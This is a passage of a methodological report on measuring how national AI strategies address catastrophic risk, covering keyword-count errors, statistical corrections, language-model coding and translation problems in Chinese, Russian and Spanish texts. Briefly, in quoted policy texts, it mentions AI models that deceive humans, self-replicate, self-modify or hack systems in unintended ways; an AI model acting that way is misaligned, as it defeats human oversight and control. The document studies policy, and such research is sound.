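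The choice of the seven documents also strongly affects the totals. The documents mention informal workers (people without a formal employment contract) more often than any other group, but one of the seven is a report largely about them. If Sumit and colleagues had chosen the AI Governance Guidelines instead of that report, the ranking might well have been different, and the documents would have included at least one passage on keeping AI under human control.

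### Latin America

The comparative studies contain too little on Latin America to support a finding in either direction. Schwab and colleagues included Brazil, Chile and Peru and had categories for loss of control and CBRN uplift. But they don't break down their figures for either risk by country, and none of their four examples of loss-of-control wording comes from Latin America. Their results on prohibitions suggest that Brazil is unlikely to have a ban related to loss of control, but a government can require tests or monitoring without a ban.

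Bendob describes a 2022 report on the region by the OECD and CAF, the Latin American development bank, that reviewed each country's AI strategy and its commitment to the OECD's principles. The report was meant to help governments use AI in public services, and it examined whether they had the capacity to do so. According to Bendob, it did not cover catastrophic risk.

Governments in the region also have a joint text, the Santiago Declaration of 2023. According to the African Union, it represents 20 countries and draws on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The declaration suggests that these governments are cooperating on ethics and regulation, but it is not evidence of what any national strategy contains.

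It is therefore an open question whether the current Brazilian and Chilean strategies mention AGI, loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. Answering it would require searching the Portuguese and Spanish originals for terms such as "inteligência artificial geral" and "riesgo existencial", and reading the passages around any match. Searching for academic studies with the same terms can easily mislead. For example, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) appeared in a Colombian journal and has "riesgo existencial" and "riesgo catastrófico global" among its Spanish keywords, but it analyses only texts from the United States.

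### American texts on AI as a security issue

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat something as a security issue, which can then justify exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the securitization of AI in 25 texts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and the *New York Times*. One of the 30 codes they applied to the texts is "catastrophic", so theirs is one of the few studies that looked for catastrophic risk by name.

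They published figures for how often two codes occur together:

| Code | With "catastrophic" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 14 | 13 |
| Security | 29 | 90 | 25 |
| Regulation | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 11 | 18 |

Catastrophe appears alongside control and regulation more often than threats and adversaries do, and it never appears alongside militarization. This suggests that writers worried about catastrophe mostly discuss how to govern AI, while those worried about a hostile country discuss armies. However, the code "control" could include export controls on chips as well as human control of an AI system, so the 41 co-occurrences may not all be about loss of control.

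The figures also combine all three kinds of author, so we can't tell from the totals how many of the "catastrophic" passages governments wrote. The corpus includes statements by the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that campaigns on extreme risks, and a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the idea of AI as a threat to all of humanity mainly among the technical and scientific organisations. In government texts they found two other patterns, one built around adversaries and urgent action and the other around preventing future risks.

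Even within the United States, the findings depend heavily on which government document a study analyzes. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "risk" and "regulation" were the most prominent codes. A 2024 State Department statement on AI mentioned neither immediate threats nor future risks. Neither document is a national AI strategy, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

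### The regions side by side

The table doesn't rank the regions, because a result can be low simply because the study's method couldn't detect catastrophic risk. If Bendob had applied his word list to the EU's code of practice, which explicitly covers loss of control, the program would have reported terms about regulation and ethics but nothing about that risk. The last column rates the studies only as evidence about catastrophic risk, so a study can be good at its own task and still be rated weak.

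| Region | What the researchers looked for | In which texts | What they found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Near-term and structural safety (Iluobe and Selvan) | Strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, plus 35 statements | Structural risks "largely absent" | Moderate for the lack of long discussions, weak for single mentions; nothing on CBRN uplift |
| African Union | Terms for AGI, existential risk, loss of control and CBRN weapons | First 55 pages of the 2024 strategy | None of the terms, but passages on human control and autonomous weapons | Strong for those pages |
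| Arab states | Over 100 terms on infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation (Bendob) | 11 AI or digital strategies | Most emphasis on digital infrastructure | None, because no term refers to catastrophic risk |
| United Arab Emirates | Prohibitions related to loss of control (Schwab and colleagues) | Mainly ethics guidelines | Nearly three quarters of those in the 20-jurisdiction sample | Moderate, because the wording is open to interpretation |
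| India | Themes, risk words and opportunity words (Sumit and colleagues) | Seven policy documents | Risk mostly in sections on regulation and security | Very weak |
| India | Terms for general AI; provisions on loss of control (Schwab and colleagues) | First 52 pages of the 2018 strategy; 2025 guidelines | A definition of general AI; human approval for critical actions | Strong for these two texts |
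| Latin America | Provisions on loss of control and CBRN uplift (Schwab and colleagues) | Laws, bills, guidance and strategies in Brazil, Chile and Peru | No separate figures for either risk | Too little for a finding |
| Europe | Provisions on loss of control and CBRN uplift (Schwab and colleagues) | EU law and code of practice; texts from four other European countries and two EU members | All five loss-of-control provisions that apply before a model's release are in EU texts | Strong for EU rules, weak for national strategies |
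| North America | AI pursuing its own goals (Hung and colleagues) | 684 US federal documents, including failed bills | 38 documents | Moderate, because the language model also flags false matches |
| North America | "Catastrophic" as a code (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells) | 25 US texts from government, experts and media | Frequent links with control and regulation | Weak for the government's own position |
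| East Asia | AGI (Koundouri and colleagues) | Chinese rules on specific uses of AI; Japanese texts, partly secondary | No mention reported | Weak, because the corpus omits China's national strategy |
| East Asia | Provisions on loss of control and CBRN uplift (Schwab and colleagues) | Texts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | A Taiwanese framework covers CBRN uplift; South Korea's AI act names neither risk | Moderate for these two texts |

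## How can keyword counts mislead?

A keyword count can flag passages unrelated to catastrophic risk and miss passages that describe the risk in words the researcher didn't think of. A researcher who knows how often each error occurs can correct the total with simple arithmetic. A count of zero can't be corrected this way. Even if 12 randomly chosen strategies contain no mention of the risk, about a fifth of all strategies could still mention it.

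### False matches and missed passages

"Loss of control" is also used in data protection, where it refers to people losing control over their personal data. "Catastrophic" often describes floods, so it may appear in a strategy that promotes AI for weather forecasting. A program that ignores punctuation will find "general AI" in "In general, AI raises productivity". Real strategies contain similar false matches, such as "general AI literacy" in Canada's and "AI Alignment with African Aspirations" in the African Union's.

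Abbreviations can also produce false matches. A program that converts the text to lower case and searches for "agi" will also find it in "managing", "imaging" and "agile", and most government plans contain at least one of these words. Searching only for the whole word "AGI" in capitals solves this. For other terms, matching part of a word helps, because "catastroph" finds both "catastrophe" and "catastrophic".

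Passages that a keyword search misses are harder to notice because they don't appear in its results. A rule that operators must be able to shut a system down at any time concerns loss of control even if it never uses that phrase. The resolution to "maintain human control over AI" that the African Union's strategy cites doesn't contain the phrase either. The four texts on loss of control that Schwab and colleagues compared all word it differently.

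Careful thought can improve a keyword list only up to a point. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022), a methods paper on finding relevant documents, gives two likely reasons. People can refer to the same thing, especially an abstract one, in many ways, some of them indirect. The words a researcher thinks of first can also block others from coming to mind. But a list long enough to catch every relevant document would flag a great many irrelevant ones.

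### Correcting the total

Take an invented example in which 12 of 60 strategies discuss loss of control. A dictionary flags 15 strategies, and 9 of those really do discuss it. Precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, is 9/15, or 60 percent. Recall, the share of true items that the search flags, is 9/12, or 75 percent. The raw count suggests that a quarter of the strategies discuss loss of control, when the true share is a fifth. The correction is:

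true number = flagged items × precision / recall = 15 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 12

Multiplying by precision removes the six false matches, and dividing by recall adds the three strategies that the dictionary missed.

This corrects the total but not the list of countries, since the three missing ones haven't been identified yet. A raw total can also be right by luck. If the dictionary had flagged 12 strategies, 9 of them correctly, the total would have been exact, but the list would have wrongly included three governments and left out three others.

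Estimating precision is fairly easy, because it only requires reading the 15 flagged strategies. Recall also depends on how many of the other 45 discuss loss of control. Suppose the researcher reads a random 15 of those. There is a 46 percent chance that exactly one discusses it. One in 15 scales up to three in 45, which gives the correct total. But there is a 29 percent chance that none does, in which case the researcher would put recall at 100 percent and report 9 strategies instead of 12.

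### What can a count of zero show?

If a dictionary flags nothing, precision is 0/0 and the formula is useless. It is still possible to work out how common a subject could be without turning up in the sample. If a share p of all strategies discuss it, the chance that none of 12 randomly drawn strategies does is (1 − p)^12. By the usual convention, a value of p remains plausible as long as that chance is at least 5 percent, so the highest plausible value is:

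p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

Among 80 countries with a strategy, 22 percent is 17 or 18 governments. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Randomly drawn strategies, none of which discusses the subject | Highest plausible share of all strategies |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures assume that someone read the strategies and missed nothing. If the researcher instead used a dictionary that catches only half of the relevant strategies, the limit for 12 documents doubles to 44 percent.

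Real corpora aren't random samples either, because governments decide what to submit to the OECD's database and researchers favour documents they can find and read, as Koundouri and colleagues did. It is impossible to tell from the formula whether these choices make mentions more or less likely.

Strategies also borrow from one another. If 12 documents come from four groups of governments that share drafts or advisers, they may carry little more information than four independent documents, and the limit is then closer to 53 percent. A researcher who has collected every existing strategy has no sampling error and can ignore the table, but the search could still have missed a mention.

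### Length, copying and definitions

Longer documents are more likely to mention any given term. Suppose all governments use the phrase "existential risk" at the same average rate, once in 50,000 words, scattered at random. A strategy of 10,000 words then has an 18 percent chance of containing it, and one of 100,000 words has an 86 percent chance. Counting the documents that contain the phrase would make the government with the longer strategy look far more worried. Dividing by length gives too much weight to a single use of a word in a very short text, as it did with the OECD's declaration. Publishing the raw counts with the document lengths at least lets readers see which problem applies.

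Copied text can also inflate a count. If ten African governments quoted the same resolution on human control in their strategies, a search would find ten documents, though only one body had written it. Repeated page headers and titles in a bibliography can inflate the count within a single document.

Keyword counts also include definitions, as in India's 2018 strategy, and denials. A government that dismissed existential risk as science fiction would score as high as one that feared it. Excluding sentences that contain "not" is a poor fix, because it would also remove "we do not underestimate existential risk".

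### When the official vocabulary changes

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits for frontier models. A study of catastrophic risk should find official texts like this one, even though it isn't a national AI strategy. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the companies agree to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They also agree to make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

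A keyword list from 2023 might well have included "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "existential risk", "extinction", "loss of control" and "CBRN". None of these terms appears in the passages that The Tribune quotes. "Superintelligence" doesn't match the accord's title either, because the title spells it as two words. Yet the passages cover chemical and biological dangers, as well as models that break into systems without permission, which is at least close to loss of control.

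Adding "super intelligence" to the list would create the opposite error. On the same day, the president signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law. An agency's notice about a tax chatbot may therefore now refer to Super Intelligence, and the expanded list would flag it alongside warnings about machines that surpass people.

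The president's new name for AI was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. The older meaning is still in use. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, which the article describes as one type of AI. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover every AI system in the country.

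The change also disrupts comparisons over time. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The September order leaves earlier documents as they are and doesn't apply to statutes, so both terms will remain in use. Agencies have begun to switch. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) mentions a notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that it is updating its communications. A count of "artificial intelligence" in new federal documents could fall steeply even if interest in the subject doesn't, and a researcher who collects documents by searching for that phrase could miss the new ones. The order also calls for a proposed statutory definition within 60 days, so the meaning may change again.

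Keyword counts can also mislead when a program collects the wrong text. The hidden description field on the White House's page for *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) contains a proclamation about National Adoption Month, apparently by mistake. A program that collected descriptions instead of full texts would classify the order under child adoption, or count it as a match if it was searching for "adoption" of AI by business.

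### A better procedure

A search should start from passages known to be relevant, such as the British sentence on non-aligned AGI and the accord's clause on hacking. The researcher searches the corpus for terms from these passages, reads the results, adds any new wording to the search, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. Software can also suggest terms, a technique called query expansion. *Query Expansion for Survey Question Retrieval in the Social Sciences* (2015) found that experts' own keyword searches for survey questions had very low recall, and that automatic expansion improved both recall and precision. Adding terms that often occur near the original keywords improved recall most. Survey questions are much shorter than strategies, so the gain may differ.

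Next, somebody has to read every match in context and record whether it is a warning, an ambition, a definition, a denial, a quotation or a false match. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is a good model for this. Its researchers read policy documents line by line and gave a passage several codes when needed. They flagged uncertain cases for the team to discuss, and an editor checked samples from the whole corpus.

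Researchers can't estimate recall without reading a random sample of the documents that had no matches. They will be most tempted to skip this step, which is slow but feasible. Reading fifteen strategies of 30,000 words each would take about 30 hours at 250 words a minute.

Finally, researchers should publish their search terms and the exact texts they searched, including their dates and versions. Readers can spot the missing comma in Bendob's word list only because he printed his code. They cannot check Sumit and colleagues' word lists for similar errors because those lists are unpublished.

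### Correcting a language model's coding

A language model can recognise a shutdown requirement that contains none of the listed terms, so it may well have better recall than a dictionary. But it also makes mistakes, and the human coding used to check it can be unreliable. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, two people sorted 75 cases into five categories, such as "clearly prohibited" and "permitted with conditions". They agreed on only 43 (57 percent), for a Cohen's kappa of 0.395. On disclosure they agreed in 88 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.824. Most disagreements over the five categories were about where one category ends and the next begins. Coders deciding whether a sentence on "human oversight" concerns loss of control would face the same difficulty.

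In *Unmitigated?*, human coders judged whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk, and they agreed with the model more than with one another (kappa between coders was 0.43 to 0.72). This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how well the model identifies a specific rare risk, and a model can agree with people because it makes the same mistakes.

Keyword counts also depend on how explicit a reference must be to qualify as a mention. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a model to grade references to AI risk in companies' annual reports. For 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports had at least one passage labelled as a risk, but only 30.3 percent had an explicit one. More than a quarter of the reports with a labelled passage therefore had only weak or inferred evidence.

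Treating a model's labels as facts can bias both the results and the stated uncertainty, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains. Two methods deal with this by combining the model's labels for the whole corpus with human labels for a sample: prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. For a simple percentage, the idea comes down to one line:

corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus + (human share − model's share) in the sample

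Suppose a model flags 25 percent of 600 documents. Human coders read a random 100 and find 22 that discuss the risk, while the model flagged 30 of the same 100, wrongly flagging ten and missing two. The model overcounted by 8 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected share is 25 − 8 = 17 percent. The human sample alone would have given a higher estimate, 22 percent, because it happened to contain a larger share of flagged documents than the whole corpus. The correction also reduces the margin of error from about 7 percentage points to 6. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free packages for both methods.

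According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the correction called design-based supervised learning remains valid however biased the model is, as long as researchers know each document's chance of entering the sample that people read and no document's chance is close to zero. For example, they could read every flagged document and a random tenth of the rest, counting each document in that tenth ten times. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses spot-checks to improve its tool, but these can support the correction only if the documents were chosen with known probabilities.

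*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says it is typically sufficient for people to read 5 to 10 percent of a corpus. For a rare risk, this looks far too low. Sixty strategies with 200 passages each contain 12,000 passages, and 5 percent of those is 600. If one passage in a thousand discusses loss of control, there is a 55 percent chance that the sample contains no example. It makes more sense to sample heavily from passages that the model classified with low confidence. That requires keeping the model's probabilities as well as its final answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* also recommends keeping the probabilities, because they give more precise estimates from the same amount of human coding.

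*Large Language Model Hacking* notes that even well-designed corrections don't explicitly control the risk of missing a real effect, though they reduce the risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. Missing a real effect is the main concern for anyone who wants to claim that governments ignore catastrophic risk. Corrections also move the estimate towards the human coders' judgement, so if the coders overlook a paragraph on loss of control, the corrected figure will leave it out too.

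## What does translation add or remove?

Translation can add or remove a mention of AGI even when the translator makes no mistake. Chinese has one common term for both AGI and general-purpose AI, and several languages have one word for both safety and security. A translator into English has to choose one meaning, which makes the English text look more definite than the original. Keyword searches also miss mentions when the translator has used a different but equally accurate term. Russia's national strategy discusses AGI and its possible harms, yet searching an English translation for "AGI", "general AI" and "strong AI" returns no results.

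### One Chinese term for two kinds of AI

The term 通用人工智能 combines 通用 ("general" or "for general use") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). It is the usual Chinese term for AGI, as in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But Chinese commentators also use it for the general-purpose models that the EU's AI Act regulates.

In April 2023, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party published a summary of a meeting on the economy with the clause 要重视通用人工智能发展. "Attach importance to developing AGI" and "attach importance to developing general-purpose AI" are both accurate translations. The first implies that the party leadership wants machines that match people at most cognitive tasks, while the second could mean that it only wants better chatbots. The sentence also calls for preventing risks, which is consistent with both translations.

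Suppose 30 Chinese policy texts use a term that can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", and a careful reader would conclude that it means AGI in ten of them. "AGI" will appear in all 30 English texts if the translator always chooses it, and in none if the translator always writes "general-purpose AI". In either case, someone who reads only the English can't tell which ten texts meant AGI.

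### Safety and security

In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from the system itself, and security means protection against attackers. Spanish "seguridad" and Portuguese "segurança" cover both. The AI Act is a good example because all its language versions are official. Where the English text has "safety component" and "national security", the Spanish has "componente de seguridad" and "seguridad nacional", and the Portuguese has "componente de segurança" and "segurança nacional". Searching the Spanish text for "seguridad" therefore returns passages about safety components as well as passages about national security.

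Translation into these languages can also remove a distinction that a government made on purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A Spanish newspaper could translate both names as "Instituto de Seguridad de la IA".

The Chinese word 安全 is just as broad. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a standard for generative AI with this word in the title. CSET translates the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, while *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) cites the standard as security requirements. The contents support both translations. The committee tells companies to be cautious with any model that has the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", which is a safety matter in the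 English sense. It also lists content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, which Chinese officials would regard as a matter of state security. A count of "safety" in document titles would include this standard under one translation and omit it under the other.

### Russia's strategy in Russian and English

President Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy by Decree 490 of 10 October 2019. Paragraphs 5 and 9 of the original text, the Kremlin's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), contain the phrase «универсального (сильного) искусственного интеллекта», literally "universal (strong) artificial intelligence".

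CSET's English translation of the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) changes the Russian text's "universal" to "general". It uses "artificial general intelligence, aka strong artificial intelligence" in paragraph 5 and "artificial general intelligence (strong artificial intelligence)" in paragraph 9. The change is an interpretation, but a good one, because paragraph 9 describes a system that can solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does.

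The table gives the number of matches in paragraphs 1 to 24, which include the definitions, principles and goals:

| Text | Search term | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| English | "artificial general intelligence" | 2 |
| English | "strong artificial intelligence" | 2 |
| English | "AGI", "general AI", "strong AI" or "universal" | 0 |
| Russian | «универсальный искусственный интеллект» (universal AI) | 0 |
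| Russian | «сильный искусственный интеллект» (strong AI) | 0 |
| Russian | «общий искусственный интеллект» (general AI) | 0 |
| Russian | «универсальн» (stem of "universal") | 2 |
| Russian | «сильн» (stem of "strong") | 3, one of them false |

The short English terms fail because the decree never abbreviates "artificial intelligence". The full Russian terms fail because Russian adjectives and nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, and the strategy uses the phrase only in the genitive case. Even with the right endings, a search for "universal artificial intelligence" would find nothing, because the bracketed word for "strong" comes in the middle of the phrase. In one PDF copy, a line break also splits the phrase in paragraph 5, which can cause a simple search program to miss it.

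Searching for a word's stem, the part that stays the same, solves these problems. The only false match for «сильн» refers to Russia's strong tradition in the natural sciences.

The row for "general AI" matters most to a researcher who writes a dictionary in English and has it translated. A literal translation of "artificial general intelligence" is «общий искусственный интеллект». This is a real Russian term, used in the title of *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (Дубровский, 2021), a philosophy article on AGI and consciousness, but it doesn't occur in those paragraphs of the strategy. If CSET had translated the strategy's phrase literally, as "universal (strong) artificial intelligence", the English text would contain no match for "artificial general intelligence" either.

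### What the Russian passages contain

In paragraph 9 of its national strategy, the Russian government calls creating AGI a complex scientific and technical problem. It adds that solving it may have negative as well as positive consequences, because of the social and technological changes that accompany AI. The passage doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or weapons, or indicate how bad the consequences could be. Still, it describes a risk from AGI, which contradicts Koundouri and colleagues' claim that Russia's official AI documents don't address AGI.

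Paragraph 5 is closer to an ambition. It defines "prospective" AI methods as those aimed at fundamentally new products, including methods for developing AGI, and counts them among "artificial intelligence technologies". The government's later promise to develop AI technologies therefore formally includes work towards AGI, which a keyword search would not reveal.

The strategy also shows the problem with "safety". The Russian word безопасность occurs three times in the same 24 paragraphs. One use is in the phrase "national security". In paragraph 21, the word refers to employees in dangerous jobs, and CSET translates it as "safety". In paragraph 19, CSET translates it as "security" in the heading of a principle that forbids using AI to harm people intentionally and calls for preventing and minimising the risk of negative consequences.

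A search of the English text for "safety" therefore finds a passage about accidents at work and misses the principle closest to what English-speaking researchers call AI safety. The translator made no error, because the principle covers both deliberate harm, which is a security matter, and unintended consequences, which are a safety matter, and the heading had room for only one of the two words.

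Paragraph 8, on neural networks that are hard to interpret, has a smaller difference. According to the Russian text, their results may be questioned and «отменены человеком», roughly "overruled by a person". CSET translates this phrase as "rejected by the user", which preserves the point about trust. But a coder looking for human override of AI systems would be more likely to notice the Russian wording.

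### Later Russian texts

The CSET translation is also out of date. Putin amended the strategy on 15 February 2024 by Decree 124. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal news item, reports that the new definitions include one for "strong artificial intelligence". The Russian state news agency TASS reported about 40 pages of amendments and additions, while a 2022 printout of the entire original is 14 pages long. Anyone who treats the 2019 translation as Russia's current strategy therefore misses most of the text and the one definition that researchers studying AGI would want.

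English terms also vary in later texts. The English transcript of Putin's speech at the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) uses "strong artificial intelligence", and an English report by the Russian university HSE on government-funded research centres uses "strong AI". A dictionary containing only "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" would miss both.

A law from July 2026 could cause the opposite error. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) describes it as covering "large fundamental" AI models, so a search for "foundation model" would miss it. The law defines these models as programs with at least one billion parameters that carry out many intellectual tasks at a human level. A coder who reads only the words "at a human level" could record it as a law on AGI. But many ordinary language models have more than a billion parameters,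 so the law presumably regulates products already on the market.

### How one study built its Chinese search terms

Wasil and Durgin studied how leading figures in the United States and China describe extreme risks from AI. For China, they searched in the simplified characters used on the mainland. They started with 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and found further terms in the results, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They used existing English translations where available, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the rest.

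This is a sensible way to find relevant passages, because the later terms come from Chinese texts rather than an English list. The first term is ambiguous, but this does little harm because the researchers read the results before choosing any. However, it would be unsound to count English words in the quotations, because they come from several translators.

The study also can't show how often Chinese officials mention extreme risks. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge such risks and gave priority to prominent speakers. They describe the approach as "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive", and they don't report how many texts they searched. The same list of ten warnings could come from 20 relevant texts, a rate of 50 percent, or from 2,000, a rate of 0.5 percent.

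The list is evidence only that certain statements exist, and it matters who made them. Of the seven Chinese quotations under safety and security, four are from academics, including a warning that an "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic. The other three are from the TC260 standard, an official Chinese document. Two of those concern illegal or politically forbidden content, and one concerns dangers such as deception and self-replication. The study separately quotes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which China and other governments acknowledged possible "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

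### Three ways to search many languages

The most reliable way to find a rare term is to search the original texts. This is expensive, since it requires a separate dictionary for each language, with stems where words change their endings, and a reader who can judge each match. It also makes comparisons harder, because a thorough Russian dictionary and a hasty Korean one will make Russia look more concerned than South Korea.

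The cheaper procedure is to machine-translate everything into English and search every text with the same dictionary, but the result then depends on how the software translates a few crucial phrases. The software may also translate a phrase differently from one paragraph to the next, as CSET's human translator did with the Russian phrase.

Multilingual embeddings require neither the dictionary nor the translation. As in BERTopic, they represent meaning as lists of numbers, but passages with similar meanings get similar numbers whatever their language. A researcher could rank every passage in the corpus by its similarity to the British sentence on non-aligned AGI. Paragraph 9 of the Russian strategy might rank near the top, although it shares no words with the British text.

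The researcher still has to decide how far down the ranking to read. A single sentence about AGI in a long paragraph about universities may rank low. Models also tend to work less well for languages with little training text, such as Amharic or Kinyarwanda. And an embedding can't resolve whether 通用人工智能 means AGI when the sentence is ambiguous.

For rare risks, it makes sense to use embeddings to find candidate passages, search the original-language texts for the terms in those passages, and have someone who reads the language review the matches.

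### Tests of machine translation

De Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher (2018), in *No Longer Lost in Translation*, made the best-known early test of machine translation for methods that count words. They ran European Parliament debates in Danish, French, German, Polish and Spanish through Google Translate and compared the output with professional English translations. The word counts were very similar, as were the topics that LDA found and each topic's share of the text. They concluded that Google Translate is useful for comparative research with such methods.

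This result is encouraging for topic models of national strategies, including the one by Singh and colleagues, who translated some texts by machine. But all five languages are European, and developers have long used these same debates to train translation software. A ministry's plan in Arabic or Korean may be harder to translate accurately.

Windsor, Cupit and Windsor (2019), in *Automated content analysis across six languages*, covered more distant languages. They scored human and machine translations of sentences from United Nations documents with a standard dictionary of word categories, and found statistically significant but mostly small differences. However, their categories were broad, such as words for emotion or thinking. If the software writes "worry" where a person would write "fear", a broad category may score the same, but a search for one exact phrase fails if any word in it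 changes.

*Machine translation vs. multilingual dictionaries* (2022), by Maier, Baden and colleagues, compared two ways of preparing English, Hebrew and Arabic texts for a topic model: translating them by machine, and coding concepts with a dictionary that covered all three languages. The two methods produced mostly matching topics, especially for news articles. The dictionary gave a more detailed picture of the conflict it was designed for but missed several side topics that machine translation preserved. Catastrophic risk would be a side topic in most AI strategies, so a multilingual dictionary has to include it from the start.

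In *Cross-Lingual Classification of Political Texts Using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, Licht (2023) tested classifiers on sentences from party manifestos. With limited training data, classifiers that used embeddings were at least as reliable as those that used word counts from machine translations. They also lost less accuracy when they had to find sentences about immigration in languages absent from the training data. Immigration is a frequent subject in manifestos, so the classifiers may not perform as well on a subject that appears once in several hundred pages.

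### Why high agreement can hide a lost mention

Researchers often compare two versions of a text with cosine similarity. They treat the word counts of each version as a list of numbers, a and b, and calculate:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two versions use all words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words.

Suppose a human translation uses twenty common words 100 times each and "AGI" once. The machine translation differs only in using "GPAI", for general-purpose AI, instead of "AGI". The top of the fraction is 20 × 100² = 200,000. The bottom is 200,001, because each version also uses one other word once. The similarity is 200,000 / 200,001, or 0.999995, even though the machine translation has lost the only mention of AGI.

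An average across languages can mislead in the same way. Suppose ten strategies in each of five languages discuss AGI, and the translation software preserves the term in four languages but always replaces it in the fifth. The software has kept 80 percent of the mentions, but the governments that write in the fifth language now appear never to mention AGI, which a researcher could easily mistake for a difference in political culture. A better test is to collect known passages on AGI or loss of control in each language, translate them, and check whether the search still finds them.

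### Texts in languages that the researchers don't read

Schwab and colleagues describe their handling of translation more fully than most. They recorded the exact wording of each provision in the original language and in English. But nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean at an upper-intermediate level or better. For these languages, they used AI-assisted translation, translated the English back into the original language to check it, and had experts resolve any discrepancies. Each AI-assisted record has a confidence flag, and a second researcher must approve any flagged as low-confidence. No records were flagged as low-confidence at publication.

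Round-trip translation is good at exposing garbled sentences, but it can't expose ambiguity. German "Sicherheit" means both safety and security, so it can become "security" in English and return as "Sicherheit", passing the check even if the German ministry meant safety. The flags also apply only to passages that somebody recorded. If a translation obscures a clause on shutting systems down, there may be no record to flag.

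Translation matters particularly for South Korea, because the finding that its AI act names neither loss of control nor CBRN uplift is based on translated text, although an outside expert reviewed the results for the country. Schwab and colleagues also leave it unclear how they searched for Hebrew and Korean documents. They write that they used the same search terms in the language of the source, but also that researchers searched in languages they knew well or in English.

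Other researchers leave out documents they can't read. Papyshev and Yarime excluded strategies that had no English text. Iluobe and Selvan excluded some African speeches and statements because of "language and translation constraints", but they don't report how many or from which countries.

Benin, Egypt, Mauritania and Senegal each have a strategy in the study but no speeches, and the official language of each is French or Arabic. English is an official language in seven of the ten countries with speeches. Language may not be the reason for all four gaps, since some of these governments may have said little about AI. But the speeches probably represent English-speaking Africa better than the rest of the continent.

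All four also received a low safety rating for their strategies. Iluobe and Selvan don't say which language versions they read, so translation could have lowered some ratings. It can't fully explain the low ratings, because Morocco, whose official languages are Arabic and Tamazight, received a high rating.

### Two names for the same talks

Sometimes governments choose different wording deliberately. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the American account, both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government said it valued Washington's use of the term, but in its own statement a day later it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US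 agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

Each government chose its own name, so the difference did not come from translation, and a translator who used one name for both sides would erase it. Still, someone who searched for "super intelligence" would get the wrong impression that only the American side plans to discuss machines that surpass people. The two names are synonyms under the order that Trump signed four days later. The governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is better evidence of concern about dangerous failures than either name.

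## What does a mention or a silence say about a government's concern?

A mention or a silence is weak evidence of a government's concern on its own, and silence is usually the weaker of the two. Kenya endorsed an international declaration on catastrophic harm from AI in November 2023. The first 16 pages of its national AI strategy, published 16 months later, don't mention such harm, although Kenya had also joined an international network of AI safety institutes by then. A researcher would underestimate the government's interest by reading only those pages of the strategy and might overestimate it by reading only the declaration.

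### From words to priority to action

When a study counts mentions of a risk, readers may infer that a government that mentions the risk is aware of it, that a government aware of it makes it a priority, and that a government that makes it a priority will spend money or pass rules. If a strategy does not mention the risk, readers often infer that the government is unaware of it, does not make it a priority, and will not act on it.

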